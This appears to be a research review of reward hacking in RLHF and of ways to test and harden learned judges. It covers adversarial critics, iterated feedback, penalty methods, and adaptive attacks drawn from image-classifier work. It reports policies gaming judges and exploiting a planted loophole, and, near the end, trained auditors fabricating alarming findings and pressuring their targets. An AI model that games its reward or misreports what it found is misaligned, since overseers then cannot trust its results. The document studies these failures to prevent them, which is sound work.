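A biography may contain dozens of factual claims, and a program may fail on any of an unlimited number of inputs, so both are hard to check in full. *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic to pick out one possible flaw, which an outside tool then checks.

The method treats an output as acceptable only if it meets every requirement. If R(x, y, c) is 1 when output y meets requirement c and 0 when it doesn't, the ideal reward is

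min over c of R(x, y, c)

An output scores zero if it fails any requirement. Checking every requirement would be impractical or impossible, so the critic learns to find one that the output fails. In each round, the generator writes several outputs for a prompt, and the critic names a doubtful claim or a test case for each. An outside tool, the validator, checks it. The critic succeeds if the validator confirms the flaw, and otherwise the generator succeeds. DPO then trains the generator to prefer outputs that passed and the critic to prefer flaws that the validator confirmed.

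The critic never sets the reward by itself, so the generator's reward doesn't fall when the critic flags a mistake that isn't there. The generator can still exploit the critic by making mistakes that the critic doesn't check for.

Wu and colleagues first tested RLAC on short biographies. The validator was FactScore, a tool that checks claims against Wikipedia. They compared RLAC with FactTune-FS, which checks every claim in every training output. The scores give the share of claims that were correct:

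| Model and length | Every claim checked | Number of checks | RLAC | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, 4 sentences | 0.754 | 214,911 | 0.776 | 57,600 |
| Qwen3 4B, 8 sentences | 0.775 | 341,657 | 0.817 | 48,000 |
| Qwen3 8B, 4 sentences | 0.786 | 168,735 | 0.796 | 38,400 |
| Qwen3 8B, 8 sentences | 0.867 | 438,949 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC needed 3.7 to 7.1 times fewer checks and scored slightly higher each time. A fixed reward model scored only 0.723 in the last setting. However, FactScore was both the validator in training and the final measure, so these results can't show whether the generator learned to exploit FactScore's mistakes.

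For code, the critic proposes test cases. RLAC used 192,000 test runs, while a method that ran the dataset's existing tests used 7.86 million. Wu and colleagues report this as a 97.5% reduction, but RLAC trained on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000, so the reduction per problem was about 73%. They point out that running tests takes little compute, and that knowing which tests to write is harder. Average scores on the coding benchmarks were slightly better with RLAC, at 53.2 against 52.3 for one starting model and 56.6 against 55.9 for the other.

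### What happens when the critic stops learning

Wu and colleagues also froze the critic but kept the validator. On the biography task with the 4B model, the generator trained against the frozen critic scored 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 for full RLAC. It achieved this by writing less. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct claims, compared with 21.6 for full RLAC and 19.6 before training.

The generator had learned to evade the frozen critic, which increasingly flagged the wrong claims. By the end, about 81% of the claims the frozen critic flagged were correct, compared with about 60% for the critic that kept learning. The frozen critic's mistakes did not produce false rewards, because the validator still checked every claim it flagged.

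The same thing happened with code, where the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% within three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. The effect on the generator was smaller. With the frozen critic, it solved 92.1% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, compared with 93.3% with the learning critic, a difference of about two problems out of 164.

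Replacing the validator's verdicts with random ones was worse than freezing the critic. The share of correct claims fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. The critic can learn where to look only if its judgments are checked against a reliable outside source.

### People as the outside check

When no program can check an output, people's judgements can serve as the outside labels. The Pong experiment of 2017 showed that these judgements need to cover the agent's current behaviour. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to a language model assistant at Anthropic, updating both the reward models and the policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. They report that this efficiently improved their data and models.

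*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) attributes this to a shortage of good answers in the original data. An early policy rarely writes excellent answers, so the first reward model has few examples to learn to rank them from. New comparisons between a better policy's answers fill this gap. Bai and colleagues restarted the policy from the same supervised model each time.

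Outside chat, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tried two rounds of the same cycle with an agent in a simulated world. In 55,000 episodes, people asked the agent to build towers, and their feedback was used to train a reward model and then a new agent. The second round added feedback on the new agent to the old data. The study was a proof of concept and left open how best to alternate between training and collecting feedback.

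Wolf and colleagues studied the cycle more systematically in a simulation like the one Gao and colleagues used. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human labellers. In each of four rounds, it labelled 1,000 pairs of answers from the latest policy, and the researchers trained a new reward model, usually with 70 million parameters. They then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against the new reward model for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty.

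The gap between the proxy reward and the gold reward narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. In the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive even at high divergences when the policy restarted from the supervised model. Most versions of the method gained little after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

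Since each reward model stays fixed while a restarted policy trains against it, these results measure the reliability of a frozen judge. They also help answer whether it matters which answers people label, a question Aouad and colleagues left open. Keeping all the comparisons from every round worked best, but by the fourth round that meant four times as much data as in the first. A reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also held up much better than the first one, and since it used the same amount of data, the improvement must have come from labelling a more optimised policy's answers. The version using only the latest comparisons had four training runs, compared with eight for the others, and all the models were tiny.

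Combining old and new reward models was less effective than combining their data. Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far gave no significant improvement over using the latest one. With larger reward models (160 million parameters), averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came closer to the results from combining the data.

### Starting the policy again

A better reward model doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already exploited a worse one. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy, its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which had become so predictable that the new reward model had few better ones to reward.

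Starting partway between the earlier starting point and the trained policy gave steady improvement but did not fix the runs with the worst overoptimisation. Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust choice, though it discards any useful skills the policy had gained.

This limits how long a developer can wait before correcting a judge. Cooper updates its reward model at every step, before the policy has changed much. Human feedback arrives more slowly, and a policy may get much worse between weekly updates.

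### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for a faster correction for tasks with no answer key. Their method, Dynalize, published in October 2026, leaves the reward model unchanged. Every five training steps, a strong language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses along with their scores. It looks for undesirable habits in the responses that scored above average and may write one new penalty, with a description of the habit. A smaller language model then checks every training response against all the active penalties. The reward becomes

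R(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of active penalties that apply to y)

A penalty disappears once none of the sampled responses triggers it, so the list of penalties reflects the policy's current behaviour. If the policy later returns to an earlier behaviour, the language model has to identify it again.

These labels are a weaker anchor than an answer key because they depend on one language model to judge what is undesirable and another to recognise it. However, a penalty can describe a pattern that is visible only across many responses. Starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless, but a counselling policy trained on the reward model alone came to start about 60% of its replies that way. A policy trained to write stories used "galactic" in almost all of them.

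Baldo and colleagues trained policies with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps and tested them on separate benchmarks for counselling and creative writing:

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without the penalties, the reward model's own score was higher, but the benchmark scores fell. Dynalize reduced the later decline and reached a higher peak. In counselling, about half of its advantage near the end of training came from one of the benchmark's five criteria, which covers repeated phrases and formulaic replies, the same faults the penalties target. The other four criteria improved too, by 0.19 to 0.35 points. The same language model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, so the penalties and the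 benchmark scores may reflect some of the same preferences.

The researchers then tried to repair the reward model itself using the findings from Dynalize. From the responses generated during training, they built about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred response triggered no penalty and the rejected one triggered at least one. They trained a new reward model on these and roughly 30,000 original pairs. Accuracy on test comparisons hardly changed, rising from 78.5% to 78.6%.

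A new policy trained against the retrained reward model still hacked it. The benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and most of the exploits were new. Baldo and colleagues conclude that correcting specific biases leaves others for the policy to find, so the search for exploits has to continue during training.

Their experiment included only one round of retraining, whereas the reward models in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues kept improving for about three rounds. In the one-round experiment, a response could count as preferred only if the old reward model scored it in roughly the top quarter, so any bias that the penalties didn't mention could pass into the new training data. In the simulation, new labels came from the gold model, which could correct errors that nobody had identified.

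## How to tell whether a judge has become harder to exploit

Baldo and colleagues' retrained reward model was about as accurate as the original, and a new policy still hacked it. They found this out by freezing the new judge and training a policy against it. Many studies use easier tests, so a claim that a judge has become more robust can mean several things:

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
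|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out preference pairs | The judge ranks ordinary answers correctly | How it scores answers that an optimiser finds |
| Resistance to the adversary used in training | Retraining repaired the errors that this adversary can find | Errors that only a different search would find |
| Resistance to a fresh adversary | The repair extends to at least one unfamiliar attack | Stronger attacks, or attacks designed for this judge |
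| Gold reward of a policy trained against the frozen judge | Optimising the judge's score improves quality for this policy | Other policies, longer training, mistakes in the gold score |
| Training steps before quality falls | How long a developer can safely train in this setup | Whether the judge is accurate or just slow to change the policy |

### What accuracy predicts

Accuracy is the easiest of these tests to run and the most common. In most of the *RewardBench 2* benchmark (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model scores four answers to a prompt and gets credit if the one correct answer scores highest. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts come from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots.

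Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how useful it is. For each prompt, they drew 16 answers from an 8-billion-parameter language model and kept the one that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The correlation between the benchmark score and the average result on seven tasks was 0.87, so benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model selects among a fixed model's answers.

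The benchmark was a much poorer guide for training. The researchers used PPO to train the same language model against 17 of the reward models. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached with the same preference data. Benchmark scores could therefore be used to identify bad reward models but not to rank the decent ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not improve the language model at all, because they were built on a different descendant of Llama than it was. Reward models trained on a different kind of prompt also did worse.

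These results are weak evidence about reward hacking, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, which hides any later decline. But a high benchmark score clearly doesn't rule out serious errors. The reward model at the top of their table, with a score of 84.1, is the one Zhang and colleagues fooled with nonsense. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after RLHF.

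### Why an accurate judge can be a poor teacher

Accuracy depends only on the order in which a judge ranks answers, but a policy also learns from the size of the differences. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure these differences by the reward variance,

½ · E[(R(x, y) − R(x, y′))²]

where y and y′ are two independent answers from the policy. Suppose a policy gives good and bad answers equally often. A judge that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 has a variance of 0.0001, and one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1 has a variance of 0.16. Both rank every pair correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so the minimum is about 12 times longer with the first judge.

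Multiplying the first judge's scores by 40 would remove this difference, so the researchers put all judges on a common scale before comparing them. Even on that scale, a judge can have a low variance if it mainly separates answers that the policy rarely gives, so the same judge can suit one policy and not another.

For their main experiment, they used an existing reward model as the gold standard and a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five reward models on pairs that the gold model had labelled, and varied how many of these pairs came from the policy and how many from an existing dataset. They made a sixth judge by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order:

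| Training pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Compressed gold model | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

After one pass through the prompts, the policy's gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

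The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful, because they come from only six judges, one of which the researchers had built to be perfectly accurate and slow. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers fall together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The dataset column is more worrying for anyone who relies on a benchmark, because the most accurate of those five judges on the dataset was trained on none of the policy's answers, and Razin and colleagues report that judges of this kind were poor at training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

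High variance speeds up learning but doesn't make a judge safe. In a second experiment with four published reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score for every policy. That increase didn't lead to a higher gold reward because the reward model was inaccurate.

### Counting steps until quality falls

Differences in learning speed complicate the last test in the list. If a judge barely changes the policy, quality may take a long time to fall even if the judge makes many errors. A late decline is a good sign only if quality rises first. Adv-RM's reward models delayed the decline, and in simulation the best policy trained with them was also slightly better than the best one from ordinary training, which slow learning alone would not explain. Plotting the gold reward against the KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues did, helps to distinguish a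 judge that changes the policy slowly from a reliable one.

The number of steps depends on the optimiser too. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole planted in the prompts. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the training reward reached nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward, measured with the loophole removed, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two.

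They then left the reward unchanged and restricted the weight updates to a few directions found in a short run of supervised training on clean data. With one direction, the policy was not hacking the reward after 400 steps, and with five or ten it did not hack it for 200. The true reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes. The reward was no easier or harder to exploit than before, so step counts can be used to compare two judges only if the starting policy, the optimiser and the KL penalty are the same.

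### What happened to defences against adversarial examples

Researchers have been testing image classifiers against deliberate attempts to fool them for longer than they have been testing learned judges. In this field, an adversarial example is a picture with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers proposed many defences, but others soon broke most of them.

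*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year, and broke six completely and one partially. All seven had made the classifier's gradients useless to an attacker, which hid the classifier's errors without removing them.

One of the seven defences converted each pixel's brightness into a series of on–off values and then trained the classifier on adversarial examples. Ordinary gradients can't pass through this conversion, so its developers designed a special attack for it, and the trained classifier was right 80% of the time under that attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the conversion with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. Plain adversarial training, without the conversion, kept 47% accuracy under their attacks. The more elaborate defence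 had learned to resist a weak attack. Plain adversarial training was also one of only two defences whose claims held up, so retraining against an adversary can work if the adversary is strong.

Athalye and colleagues recommend testing every defence with an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is finished and with full knowledge of how it works. Developers took up this advice, but their tests still missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the newer defences they studied, although nearly all had passed an adaptive attack by their own developers.

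The case closest to a learned judge used one detector for each class of picture, trained to accept pictures of its own class and reject altered pictures of any other. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to hold, and write that its developers "seemed to have done everything right". But the developers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors, when it only needed to fool one. An attack that aimed at one class at a time cut accuracy from 30% to 11%.

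Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack worked on all thirteen defences, and they conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. This is a problem for methods that alternate between a judge and an adversary, because the adversary is an automated attack with a fixed objective. When the adversary stops succeeding, the judge may have no errors left, or the adversary may be unable to find the remaining ones.

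A simple check is to give the attacker more time. Tamber and colleagues report that their models looked misleadingly robust when the attacks had a small budget. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. That is too strict for reward models, since developers control how long their own policy trains and can benefit from a delay, even though a delay doesn't show that the exploits are gone.

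### An adaptive attack on a reward model

An equivalent test of a reward model would go like this:

1. Freeze the finished reward model and describe exactly how its training worked.
2. Have someone else design an attack for it, with a different starting model and a different search method from those used in training. Against Adv-RM, for example, an attacker could look for bad answers that both of its reward models overrate.
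3. Increase the attacker's budget until the success rate stops rising.
4. Check with an outside source that the high-scoring answers are really bad. Image researchers can usually skip this step because a tiny change doesn't alter what a picture shows, but an optimised answer may deserve its high score.
5. Run the same attack on an ordinary reward model trained with the same amount of data and compute.

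Nobody seems to have published this full test for an adversarially retrained reward model in 2025 or 2026. Tamber and colleagues came closest. They included an attack that their training hadn't covered, in which a language model proposes the word swaps. This attack still nearly always succeeded, but their combined training raised the average number of steps it needed from 49 to 83. Some protection carried over, but less than the training gave against the simple edits it covered.

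Tamber and colleagues also point out that the Adv-RM study didn't test its reward models against standard attacks. An obvious next experiment would be to try Zhang and colleagues' nonsense attack on a reward model hardened with Adv-RM or a similar method.

### When the evaluator makes the same mistakes

Most of these tests need a gold score, which usually comes from another model. If that model overrates the same answers as the judge does, an exploit looks like an improvement.

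Retraining can make this problem worse. Suppose a policy gives 100 bad answers, and an evaluator recognises 80 of them. The developer retrains the judge on the evaluator's labels, and the policy then replaces those 80 with good answers. The evaluator now finds no bad answers, although 20 remain. If the policy instead switches to exploits that the evaluator can't recognise, all 100 answers may still be bad, and the evaluator will again find none. Using different language models for the labels and the final evaluation helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

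Human raters are a more independent check. For one of the reward models that Adv-RM attacked, people judged far more of the attacks successful than one of the language model evaluators did. But people are slow and expensive, and they can miss a confidently stated falsehood, especially when they have little time.

Running a program on hidden tests avoids using a learned evaluator, but this is possible only for some tasks, and the result is only as good as the tests. Even careful benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 have to mix methods. Programs check whether answers follow precise instructions, and people checked every mathematics example. For factual accuracy, two language models had to agree on each label, and the researchers spot-checked the labels. A reward model that shares a misconception with both language models therefore gets credit for it.

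Researchers can also plant a flaw themselves, as Deng and colleagues did with their loophole. They then know exactly what the policy is exploiting and can measure the policy's ability without the flaw. But a planted flaw may be easier to find or repair than the flaws a judge picks up from its training data.

### What else could explain an improvement

A judge may have become harder to exploit for reasons other than the alternation. The new judge has usually trained on more recent answers, which help even without an adversary. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, training on ordinary answers from the policy raised accuracy on such answers from 58.7% to 66.0% and doubled the reward variance. Wolf and colleagues' reward models also improved when trained on ordinary answers from the latest policy. A fair test of an adversarial method therefore compares its judge with one retrained on the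 same number of fresh answers, labeled by the same source but not selected for fooling the judge.

A fair test also matches total compute. A developer could use the extra compute that a method like Adv-RM needs to train on more preference comparisons or to train a larger reward model, and both also reduce overoptimisation.

An ensemble of reward models is another natural comparison, and Bukharin and colleagues included several. Athalye and colleagues note that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than the best one alone. Razin and colleagues suggest that several reward models are less likely than one to give a policy's answers nearly equal scores. An ensemble might therefore improve a policy by speeding up its learning, without being any harder to exploit.

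A hardened judge may also just give less varied scores. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, halving all the differences between scores has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty. The policy then stays closer to its starting point and hacks the reward less, even though the judge still ranks answers in the same order.

Tamber and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale and trained 8-billion-parameter policies with two penalties. These are the shares of comparisons in which an AI evaluator preferred the trained policy to its starting model:

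| Reward model | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.5% | 52.5% |
| Combined adversarial training, medium strength | 57.5% | 55.4% |

Doubling the penalty made the policy trained with the ordinary reward model worse, so a stronger penalty probably doesn't explain the hardened model's advantage. But the differences are small, and the experiment tried only two penalties.

### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

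Changing the judge's task can also reduce reward hacking. For example, in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit other models by questioning them and looking for unwanted behaviour.

The researchers began with two pointwise rewards, which score each investigation separately. One measured how concerning the findings were when the auditor examined production models. The other gave a pass or fail when the auditor examined target models with a hidden behaviour, which the researchers had planted in the models' instructions. The auditor hacked both rewards, by manufacturing alarming findings or by reporting conclusions it hadn't established. Planting the behaviour gave the researchers a known right answer, but the reward still depended on judging whether the auditor had found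 good evidence for it.

They then switched to a pairwise reward, in which a judge compares two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. This was more robust, probably because comparison with a more careful investigation makes unsupported claims easier to detect.

Even with the pairwise format, the researchers had to include targets with no planted behaviour to keep the auditor from raising too many false alarms. In the best version, these targets made up half of each training batch. That version's auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. The realism score for its investigations also rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although the reward didn't target realism separately.

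Rosu and Wang also sorted 81,000 transcripts by the auditor's strategy. The best auditor had come to rely on controlled experiments, in which it varied the scenario and compared the target's responses. The auditors trained on pointwise rewards had become aggressive or manipulative, and some pressed their targets for confessions. This evidence is useful because it describes the auditors' behavior and doesn't rest only on their final scores.

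The comparison between pass-or-fail and pairwise rewards is the most informative, since both used planted behaviours. The best version also trained on harmless targets, so its gains can't all come from the pairwise format. But RARO was less accurate without pairwise comparison, which shows that the format can matter in adversarial training too. A study that introduces pairwise judging and repeated retraining together therefore needs a version with a frozen pairwise judge to show what the retraining added.
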